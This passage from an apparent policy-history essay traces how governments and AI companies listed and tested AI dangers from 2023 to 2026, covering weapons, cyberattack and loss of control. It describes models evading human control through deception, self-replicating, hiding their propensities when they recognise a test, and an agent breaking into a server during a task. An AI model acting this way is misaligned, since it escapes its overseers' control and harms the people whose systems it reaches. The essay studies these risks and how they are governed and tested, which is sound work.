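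Amodei may have put biology first simply because it seemed both near and deadly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) quotes his spoken testimony, in which he said the medium term had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". The forecast has held up fairly well. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. But Anthropic made both the forecast and the later judgment, and in 2023 Amodei gave the public only a coarse summary of the research. Senators could not check from his testimony how hard the missing steps were, or whether a chatbot could teach the hands-on skill that Vogel thought analysts underestimated.

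Senators from both parties heard the message. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), lists three Democrats and two Republicans as present, and Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* led with the weapons scenario. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that two senators had already proposed a bipartisan bill to examine whether advanced AI could help people develop bioweapons.

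### The July 2023 commitments, item by item

Four days before the hearing, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, has eight commitments. The first is to red-team new models, meaning to attack or misuse them deliberately in order to find their faults. The companies promised to give "significant attention" to five things:

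1. Biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making it easier to design, acquire or use a weapon.
2. Cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.
3. The effects of a model's interaction with other systems and its use of tools, including "the capacity to control physical systems".
4. The capacity of models to copy themselves, or "self-replicate".
5. Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

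The other seven commitments are less specific about dangers. The companies agreed to share information about risks and dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves and insiders, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and mark AI-generated audio and images. They also promised to publish reports on what their models can do, study bias and privacy, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

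Self-replication and control of physical systems became official risk categories in July 2023, when the companies voluntarily promised to test for them. Control of physical systems could cover a person misusing a robot as easily as a system acting on its own. The text does not mention deception by a model, loss of control or nuclear weapons. The White House did not explain why nuclear weapons were left out, but the secrecy that makes nuclear knowledge hard to score may be the reason.

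| Danger | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | White House test list, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | No scenario | Part of "weapons acquisition" | Listed first | Listed first, with radiological |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Listed second |
| Persuasion and disinformation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
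| Deception by the model itself | Out of scope | Yes | As a means of evading control | No |
| Escape or self-copying | Out of scope | Yes | Under "evading human control" | Self-copying only |
| Control of physical systems | Yes, by attackers | No | No | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Out of scope | No | No | Yes |

Self-replication may have made the White House list because a test for it already existed. According to Shevlane and colleagues, the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release, so OpenAI and Anthropic were promising something they had done before. But officials did not list everything that testers could test. Google DeepMind was testing for manipulation, using a game in which a model tries to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a chosen word, and manipulation did not appear on the list.

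Summaries of the commitments made them look more weapons-centered than they were. The heading of the red-teaming commitment refers broadly to misuse, societal risks and national security, but its only specific examples are "bio" and "cyber". The cover page mentions biological, cybersecurity and societal risks. Ee and O'Brien, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, picked out cybersecurity and biosecurity as the priority areas and did not discuss self-replication. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) summarized the list as cyber capabilities, "autonomous system control", societal risks, national security in general and all four kinds of CBRN threat. Their summary added nuclear threats, the only CBRN category the commitments leave out, and dropped self-replication, which the commitments include. This is a small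 slip in a careful paper, but it shows how easily people summarizing a list can fill in a familiar category. People who know the commitments only from such summaries will tend to think that officials paid less attention to autonomous behavior than they did.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the text for the September group, keeps all five items but asks companies to consider them only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". It also covers any model more powerful than the signing company's own best, including models from companies behind the industry leaders, whereas the July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market.

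Wang and colleagues later scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, although a company with good security would also score badly if it kept its measures secret. A single indicator covers the whole list of risks to test for, so the scores don't show whether companies took self-replication as seriously as biological risks, and the White House had set up no system for finding out.

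### Who carried the lists

Several people contributed to more than one of these documents. Shahar Avin of Cambridge co-wrote the 2018 report and both 2023 papers, and seven people worked on both 2023 papers. Amodei and Jack Clark were at OpenAI when they contributed to the 2018 report. By 2023 both were at Anthropic. Clark co-wrote that year's paper on model evaluation, and Amodei testified to the Senate. Four of the seven companies that made the July commitments (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) had employees among the 2023 papers' authors. Ee and O'Brien report that the same four companies founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the White House announcement.

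In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had paid to place many such people inside government. The foundation, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Fortune's summary of the investigation, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). The three senators leading AI legislation with Chuck Schumer each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July hearing and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the State Department. Critics in Politico's report feared that the network was steering Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology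 companies now.

Lazzaro calls this influence covert, although Open Philanthropy published its grants, including $2,869,940 for the 2022 fellows. According to the foundation's job description, fellows in the executive branch help with "writing and editing policy documents", so they could affect official texts. The description also says that fellows support their host offices, so an official would normally have had to approve their drafts.

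In December 2023, Politico reported on the RAND Corporation, a research institute that has advised the American government since the 1940s. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated Politico's findings in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts for Executive Order 14110, mainly for its section on safety. Cruz added that the order includes all six recommendations a RAND official made to the Senate in September 2023. He also noted that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for its "work on potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and that Matheny was a trustee of a body that oversees Anthropic.

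Cruz's letter gives only an unfriendly paraphrase of RAND's reply, in which a spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. According to the letter, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before the president signed the order. Cruz and RAND therefore agree that RAND contributed but disagree about how much. Other parts of the letter are less reliable. Cruz calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which is wrong, although Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The letter's main complaint is that the order would help the government censor speech, and it contains no objection to the weapons categories. The match between RAND's recommendations and the order could mean that RAND shaped the text or that both drew on proposals already in circulation, such as the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues.

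The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes another case, using government records obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Matheny, then a White House official, hired Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded and Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. The hire used the same 1970 law that Politico had described, but here the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The article acknowledges that such ties don't prove donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often choose people who already agree with them. The main policy it credits to Buchanan, restricting chip exports to China,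 has little to do with how anyone lists AI risks.

Political scientists have a less accusatory term for such a network: an epistemic community, meaning a group of experts who share beliefs about how a problem works and what to do about it, and whom officials consult when they are unsure. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues apply the idea to AI safety in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They trace how the community formed around effective altruism (a movement that tries to find where money and work do the most good) and concern about human extinction, and how it spreads its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In a summary of the research for a talk at Princeton CITP, they argue that the community is assured of a continued say in debates about AI because its members work across industry, universities and policy organizations.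 They worry that its claims are gaining influence in debates about which harms matter and what to do about them.

Haydn Belfield, who co-wrote the 2018 report, had earlier applied the same concept to the wider community of AI researchers, including those who protested against their own employers. Belfield attributed their successes to a shared culture and to the bargaining power that came from their scarce skills. That scarcity helps explain why officials relied so heavily on company staff and funded fellows in 2023, when few other people understood the technology well enough to write about it.

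The network better explains why official lists include self-replication and evading control than why they emphasize weapons. If funders had been able to set the order, and if they cared most about long-term risks, as critics quoted in Politico believed, loss of control should have come first. But their interests were broader. Open Philanthropy filed its 2022 grant for the fellows under both AI risk and "Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness", so some fellows may have arrived in Washington with biology already in mind. The public record shows who paid them and where they worked, but no published draft shows a fellow adding, removing or reordering an item on an official list.

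## October and November 2023: the American order and the Bletchley summit

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Two days later, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The order is a good test of whether officials took their AI risks from existing agencies, because it names three dangers and assigns work on them, with deadlines. If they did, the order should have given weapons and cyberattack to agencies that already dealt with them, and left any danger without an agency unassigned.

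### A definition in three clauses

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists the dangers in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". This is a general-purpose model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples of such risks, and each has a counterpart in the paper Anderljung and colleagues had published in July.

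| Danger | Research paper, July 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons" | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for people without expertise who want to make, obtain or use CBRN weapons |
| Cyberattack | "Harnessing unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm" | "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets |
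| Control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
| Disinformation | Persuasive, individually tailored disinformation | Not in the definition |

The drafters rewrote the first two clauses heavily. They added radiological and nuclear weapons and dropped the word "new", so help with an existing nerve agent also counts. In the cyber clause, they replaced wording about the scale of the harm with wording about a technique. They changed the control clause much less, replacing "evading" with "permitting the evasion of", adding "or oversight" after "control", and changing "and" to "or".

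These small changes broaden the control clause. A model now qualifies through deception alone, without obfuscation. "Permitting" also leaves open who does the evading. In the research paper it is the model, but the order might also cover a model that a person uses to hide something from a regulator.

The shared wording is strong evidence that the control clause came from the research paper or a related draft. Government weapons and cyber specialists may have edited the clauses about their own fields, while no office had the same reason to edit the control clause. That would fit the inherited-agencies explanation, but it is a guess, since no draft of the order is public.

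Paul Scharre, director of studies at the think tank CNAS, annotated the definition three days after Biden signed the order. In CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), he called all three risks "somewhat speculative", though leading models already showed early signs of the abilities. Scharre had commented on a draft of the July paper and was not hostile to the subject. He described all three risks the same way, so the evidence available in late 2023 doesn't obviously explain any large differences in how agencies later treated them.

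### Who received the work

The table lists the main tasks assigned in sections 4.1 to 4.4 of the order, with deadlines counted from October 30, 2023. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and OSTP is the White House science office.

| Danger | Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Energy | Plan and develop tools to test whether models produce nuclear, biological, chemical and some other threats | July 26, 2024 |
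| | Homeland Security | Evaluate how people could misuse AI to make CBRN weapons, and report to the president | April 27, 2024 |
| | Defense | Commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity | February 27, 2024 |
| | OSTP | Write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | April 27, 2024 |
| | Commerce, through NIST | Start work with industry on technical standards for the screening | April 27, 2024 |
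| | Agencies that fund life science | Make grant recipients buy from suppliers that follow the framework | 180 days after the framework |
| | Homeland Security | Develop stress tests of the screening, then report every year | 180 days after the framework |
| Cyberattack, including attacks on infrastructure | Commerce | Propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models with potential for malicious cyber use | January 28, 2024 |
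| | Commerce | Propose rules making foreign resellers of cloud services check customers' identities | April 27, 2024 |
| | Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure | Assess the risks of using AI there, including cyberattack | January 28, 2024, then yearly |
| | Treasury | Publish advice to financial firms on AI and cybersecurity | March 28, 2024 |
| | Defense and Homeland Security | Try out AI tools that find and fix flaws in government software | April 27, 2024; reports by July 26 |
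| CBRN weapons and cyberattack | Commerce, through NIST | Start work on guidance and benchmarks for testing harmful capabilities, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity" | July 26, 2024 |
| All three, in part | Commerce | Make developers report test results, including any on self-replication | January 28, 2024 |
| Evasion of human control | None | No task of its own | None |

Evasion of control therefore got neither an owner nor a report. It got a reporting line, and even that covers a slightly different danger. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to make developers of the largest models report to the Commerce Department. The reports had to include results from red-teaming. Until NIST wrote guidance on how to red-team, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on four subjects:

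1. Whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.
2. Whether it could find software flaws and develop ways to exploit them.
3. Its use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events".
4. The possibility of "self-replication or propagation".

These match the first four items on the list that companies had accepted at the White House in July, in the same sequence, but the fifth item, societal risks, is missing. The order therefore contains two lists with different origins, which the drafters did not reconcile. The definition covers deception but not self-replication, while the interim reporting duty does the reverse. If a developer found that its model had lied to testers about what it was doing, the model might fit the third clause of the definition, but the interim list had no entry under which to report the lie.

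The reporting duty was weak in other ways. A company had to report only tests it had conducted, so one that never tested for self-replication had no results to send. Scharre pointed out that the order didn't specify what would happen if officials found a company's safety measures inadequate, and that companies did not need approval before releasing a model.

The interim threshold for reporting was also high, at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Scharre cited leaked information that training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of that, and officials said they had set the number to catch future models. Biology was the only danger with its own threshold, which was a thousand times lower and applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses.

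NIST and the Energy Department were free to test whether models evade control, the third danger, but neither had instructions to do so. NIST had to write general guidelines for red-teaming, which the order defines broadly enough to include a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". The Energy Department's list of threats was only a minimum.

### Does the division of work fit inherited agencies?

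Most of the table fits the inherited-agencies explanation well. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and Homeland Security had an office for weapons of mass destruction. Both received tasks close to their existing work, and Biden told Energy to use "existing solutions where possible". Section 4.7 follows the same pattern by requiring security reviews of government data that might help people build CBRN weapons.

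Section 4.5 of the order, which deals with synthetic content such as faked images and audio, fits this explanation less well. Synthetic content is missing from the three-part definition, and no weapons or cyber agency had it as a main responsibility. Even so, the order gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways to label and detect such content, and required it to write guidance later. Biden could have asked Commerce for a similar report on evasion of control, although the lack of an agency responsible for that risk made such a request less likely.

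Voters had already seen faked images but not evasion of control, and this difference may matter more. The order refers to sexual images of children and of real people who had not consented. This favors the political legibility explanation, since officials could show the public a harm that was already happening. It is also consistent with a simpler view, that present harms deserved attention before a speculative one. But that view doesn't explain the weapons tasks if Scharre was right that the weapons risk was speculative too.

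President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, after all the fixed deadlines in the table had passed. Two of the resulting reports show how agencies treated the three dangers.

### The Homeland Security report

Homeland Security's weapons office wrote the department's 24-page report. The office finished it in late April 2024, about when it was due, but the department did not publish it until June 21, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

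Many of its recommendations applied methods that security agencies already used. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes proposals for common rules on classifying information about AI and CBRN, and for identity checks on buyers of high-risk tools. The office also wanted criteria for withholding some chemical and biological data, such as genetic sequences linked to a pathogen's virulence, from public databases that AI developers might use for training. Model testers who passed a background check or held a security clearance would receive training on CBRN threats.

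In a proposal closer to an AI evaluation, the office suggested that the government write standard questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop found it unclear what this would involve. These questions would identify a model that recites a recipe, but they would show much less about whether a novice could follow it in a laboratory. Vogel had found the same gap in earlier intelligence assessments.

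Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, told FedScoop that the leading AI companies had all promised to address such threats but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". The report also listed companies' "inconsistent access" to experts on chemical and biological threats as a risk. This is fairly direct evidence of how an existing agency keeps a risk category in use, since the office had people who knew the subject and the companies were unsure how to keep their promise.

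In an interview for GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, Callahan said AI would "lower barriers to entry for all actors, including malign actors". The order's weapons clause uses nearly the same phrase. By mid-2024, the office had adopted the researchers' argument that software would give people skills they lacked, and used it to explain its own work.

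### The report on open models

The other report came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that mostly handles telephone, internet and radio policy. Section 4.6 of the order had called for advice on models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA collected 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open models and recommended that the government monitor them instead.

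NTIA copied the three-part definition into its glossary, but in the chapter on public safety it considered only "two discrete public safety risks", CBRN weapons and cyberattack. It dealt with the third danger mainly in a footnote.

That footnote, in NTIA's *Glossary*, describes evasion of control as an "as-yet speculative risk". NTIA reasoned that a system would need abilities beyond those of any known model and wider permissions than developers were giving. AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. NTIA saw a particular problem with open models, because users can remove safeguards and run a model with more permissions than its developer intended. But it concluded that it "cannot yet meaningfully discuss these risks in greater depth".

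NTIA was right about the agents of mid-2024, which were too unreliable for most real work. But it did not apply the same standard to weapons. *Public Safety*, its chapter on the two accepted risks, says that no current model gave people more help with CBRN tasks than they could find on the internet, and that the added cyber risk of open models was unclear. By NTIA's own account, all three dangers lay largely in the future, but it spent pages analyzing two of them and put the third in a footnote.

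One difference was that NTIA had research to cite on weapons. It drew repeatedly on a RAND red-team study of AI and biological attacks published that January. NTIA could also rely on other agencies. It advised that monitoring CBRN or cyber risks might require working with agencies that had the relevant expertise, and that others should defer to agencies already monitoring AI risks in their own fields. Both the ease-of-measurement and the inherited-agencies explanations fit here, and the report does not distinguish between them.

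The appendix uses a weapon as its worked example of how the government might monitor a risk. A grid plots the education a person would need to make the weapon with a model's help, from that of an ordinary adult to a doctorate, against where that person could get the materials, from a local shop to a heavily regulated supplier. Each square gives a suggested response. If someone with a master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If making it required a doctorate and materials from a lightly regulated supplier, the government could choose not to act.

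NTIA could have drawn a similar grid for loss of control. Its footnote already listed what an agent can do unaided and what permissions people give it as things to measure. An official could grade the agent's abilities by the length of task it can finish, and its permissions by the accounts and machines it can reach. The agent that broke into a server while writing a market report would rate higher on the grid if it could finish longer tasks or had wider access. Writing such a grid in 2024 did not require a capable agent, just as NTIA did not need a model that helped with weapons.

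NTIA left some room to add loss of control later. It recommended that the government also track "unlikely risks", and suggested agents' ability to manipulate their surroundings as a possible indicator. It wanted research on "risks of human deception" alongside biological and cyber risks. Though scattered, these phrases show that NTIA had postponed the third danger rather than rejected it.

### The British paper and the Bletchley Declaration

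The British government published three documents in the week before the summit. Its announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, describes one as a study of generative AI's security risks up to 2025, based partly on intelligence assessments. Another was an annex on future risks by GO-Science, the government's science office, which had consulted more than 50 experts between April and September. The annex begins with a general warning that frontier systems "can exhibit dangerous capabilities".

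The main document was the UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*. The government's summary lists misuse, social harms and loss of control as particular concerns, putting loss of control on the same level as misuse. According to the paper, many experts worried that loss of control was a real possibility and "could be permanent and catastrophic". For that to happen, AI systems would need some control over important systems, such as military or financial ones. The paper then calls this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". A forum post from that week, *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”*, reproduces the relevant passages.

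The paper's mixed tone may reflect its reviewers. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many of the more extreme forecasts. The reviewers only provided comments, and the government stated that the paper was not its policy. Because no department had to defend the paper or act on it, loss of control was easy to include.

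*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) says that substantial risks may come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and they encouraged developers to be open about their plans for preventing "misuse and issues of control". China and the United States both signed, and the need for their agreement may explain the mild wording.

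The declaration treats misuse and control problems as two causes of harm, and cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas where either could do damage. This handles the server break-in better than the American definition. The break-in is a cybersecurity harm whether a user ordered it or the agent did it unprompted, and only the cause differs. Control problems and weapons are therefore not alternatives on a single list. The summit also held a separate session on control, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) records under the title "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI".

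The table grades the texts by the four degrees of recognition: mention, category, duty and funded test.

| Text | Weapons and cyberattack | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Duty, for agencies and companies | Category; a weak duty for self-replication only |
| NTIA report | Category, with a chapter and a worked example | Mention |
| British discussion paper | Category, under misuse | Category |
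| Bletchley Declaration | Category, as areas of special concern | Category, as one of two causes of harm |

None of these texts provides a funded test for any danger. The order comes closest with the Energy Department's testing tools, but a president cannot appropriate money, so the department had to do the work with whatever funds Congress provided. The department already had laboratories and staff, an advantage that a new program on loss of control would have lacked.

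Britain also had weapons laboratories and a cyber agency, yet its officials included loss of control in both the paper and the declaration. American officials included it in their definition too. Existing agencies therefore explain how governments divided the work much better than they explain which dangers officials named. In Washington, loss of control became less prominent when Biden assigned tasks, and again when NTIA decided what it could usefully discuss. The governments at Bletchley assigned no tasks, so the declaration is poor evidence of what any of them would have done with staff and a budget.

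## 2024: institutes turn the categories into tests

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, and the United States set up an institute of the same name inside NIST. Officials had previously only needed to describe dangers, but the institutes' staff had to turn each one into a test they could run on a model and score. If officials list the dangers that testers can test for, weapons and cyberattack should have been much easier to turn into tests than loss of control.

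### What the two institutes planned to test

DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from Britain's science and technology department, set four priorities for early evaluations: dual-use capabilities (such as help with cybercrime or biological science), societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Under loss of control, the department planned to study "abilities and tendencies" such as deceiving operators, self-copying and adapting to human attempts to intervene. Britain assigned this work to paid staff, while Biden's order had given no agency a task on evasion of control.

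By February 2024 the word "tendencies" had gone, and the heading in UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) was "autonomous systems". Under it, the testers planned to study whether models could copy themselves online, persuade or deceive people, and create AI models more capable than themselves. The institute also described the government's October discussion paper as covering "autonomous systems", although the government's own summary of that paper used "loss of control". That phrase still appears elsewhere in the institute's document, so officials were probably not avoiding the subject. More likely, the testers described the part of it they knew how to test.

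Their stated reasons support that reading. UK AISI described its evaluations as measuring capabilities, and limited its first agenda to significant, plausible risks where it or a partner had expertise. This is unusually direct evidence for the measurability explanation. It also fits the explanation based on inherited agencies, since a government tends to have expertise where it already has an agency. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, named potential for harm as the institute's main criterion, but added that it favored areas where government had special expertise, such as national security.

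The first results came in May 2024, in UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). The institute had tested whether five public models could help with cyberattacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, and could act as agents in ways that people might find hard to control. So within seven months of the summit, part of the loss-of-control risk had reached the highest of the four degrees of recognition, the funded test.

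The American institute began with less detail. Its strategic vision, which NIST announced that month, rested on two principles: that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Its priorities are clearer from its early tests. In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the Americans testing biology and the British testing cyber skills. A month later, the two institutes reported on OpenAI's o1 and again covered both fields. Both reports also measured skill at software and AI development, which bears on whether a model could help build its successors, but neither had a section on deception.

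### The October 2024 memorandum

On October 24, 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided the testing of frontier models among agencies. The table shows how section 3.3 of the White House text divides the work, with deadlines counted from the signing.

| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests | Deadlines for classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | US AISI | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Ability to test by February 21, 2025 |
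| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Energy Department, through its nuclear security agency | Ability to test by February 21, 2025; first evaluation by April 22 |
| Chemical and biological | US AISI | Energy Department, after planning with Homeland Security and US AISI | Plan by May 22, 2025; pilot project by July 21 |
| "System autonomy" | US AISI | None | None |

Autonomy had become more prominent since the 2023 order. By April 2025 the American institute was to test at least two models before release, if companies cooperated. Its checks had to include whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could automate the building of other dangerous models. Under the same section, the institute also had to write guidance for developers, but the listed topics include measuring biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and omit autonomy. "Malicious"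 also poorly describes an agent that breaks into a server to finish a market report.

The table seems to strongly support the explanation that the categories follow existing agencies. Every danger with an older agency behind it got a classified program, while autonomy got only the new institute. The table gives weaker support to the explanation that officials chose dangers they could measure. Biden told the NSA and the Energy Department to "develop the capability" to run their tests, which implies that they did not yet have it in the form he wanted. A danger therefore did not need a finished test to be included, though officials may have felt surer that they could build a test for nuclear risks than for autonomy.

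Every deadline in the table fell after Biden left office. President Trump replaced the memorandum on June 5, 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), which describes a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. The new text still addresses control, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists among its aims that AI systems in military and intelligence use be "robust, steerable, controllable". This requirement applies to systems the government itself deploys, which the American institute's tests of frontier models had never covered.

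In November 2024 the American institute also gathered the agencies into a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department, including its digital and AI office and the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce's domains were nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". The list does not mention autonomy, which the memorandum had named four weeks earlier, though "and more" may include it.

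A March 2026 NIST presentation (2026) still listed the same departments, with the NSA shown separately. By May, NIST counted participants from more than ten agencies. The institute that chairs the taskforce, now called CAISSI, has since said it will concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*), which closely fits the measurability explanation.

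### Which dangers the company frameworks shared

Companies wrote their own lists over the same period. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to publish safety frameworks listing the capabilities that would require them to add safeguards or stop. The nonprofit METR, formerly part of the Alignment Research Center, first compared the early frameworks that August and found thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattack, autonomous replication and automated AI research.

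Twelve companies had frameworks when METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in 2025. Based on METR's table of the dangers each framework covers, eleven include biological or chemical weapons, eleven include some form of cyber misuse, and six include AI that automates AI research. Five name something close to loss of control: Google DeepMind ("misalignment"), Magic, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Six include nuclear weapons, always as part of CBRN.

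Almost all the companies therefore listed weapons and cyber risks, as governments did, but they differed on the rest. OpenAI explained its choice in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, which sets criteria a danger must meet before the company tracks it, including that it be measurable. OpenAI put autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards on a secondary list for further research. It put nuclear and radiological weapons there too, which suggests that it applied the criteria with some consistency. The US government had less reason to demote those weapons because it had the Energy Department's laboratories.

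### The argument in five premises

The case that weapons are easier to measure than loss of control goes roughly like this:

1. A weapons danger can be reduced to a capability, meaning what a model enables a person to do.
2. Testers can turn the capability into questions or tasks with known answers.
3. They can compare the result with a threshold above which somebody must act.
4. Loss of control depends on propensity as well as capability.
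5. A model that recognizes a test may hide its propensity.

If all five hold, an official who wants numbers will get them for weapons but something much less reliable for loss of control. The five hold to quite different degrees.

### Weapons as questions with answers

Testers can reduce a risk to a capability because they assume that someone wants to cause harm and ask how much the model would help. In "Early lessons", UK AISI describes how its staff map a pathway to harm, identify the capabilities that would remove an obstacle along it, write tests for those capabilities, and decide in advance which results would be alarming. The institute concedes that factors outside the model also affect the risk, and that detailed pathways often depend on sensitive information about real attackers. An agency with access to classified intelligence therefore has an advantage over a university.

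Question sets are the easiest tests to run. UK AISI put 101 microbiology questions to language models released between 2021 and 2023 and reported that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 60. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known public set, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers left out the most dangerous knowledge and asked about related facts, on the theory that a model that knows those facts probably knows the dangerous ones too. GPT-4 answered about 82 percent of the biology questions correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

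WMDP's questions were written after the official list of risks, which also complicates the idea that officials list what testers can test. Li and colleagues open their paper by citing Biden's executive order and its concern with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and they present the questions as a way to measure those risks.

Cyber tests come closest to the ideal. In a "capture the flag" exercise, testers hide a piece of text on a target computer, and the agent passes only if it finds the text. UK AISI found that models completed apprentice-level tasks 9 percent of the time in late 2023 and 50 percent two years later. In 2026 the testers moved on to simulated multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one from start to finish, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

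Biology is harder to test, because a model's correct answer doesn't show that someone could use it to grow a culture in a lab. Uplift studies try to address this by testing people. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND gave teams of three up to seven weeks to plan a fictional attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Expert judges scored the plans, and the scores showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The main comparison included only about a dozen teams, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

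OpenAI ran a bigger study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group also got GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI judged neither gain statistically significant, though the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that it had corrected too strictly for the number of comparisons. Both studies graded written answers, and the models they used are long obsolete.

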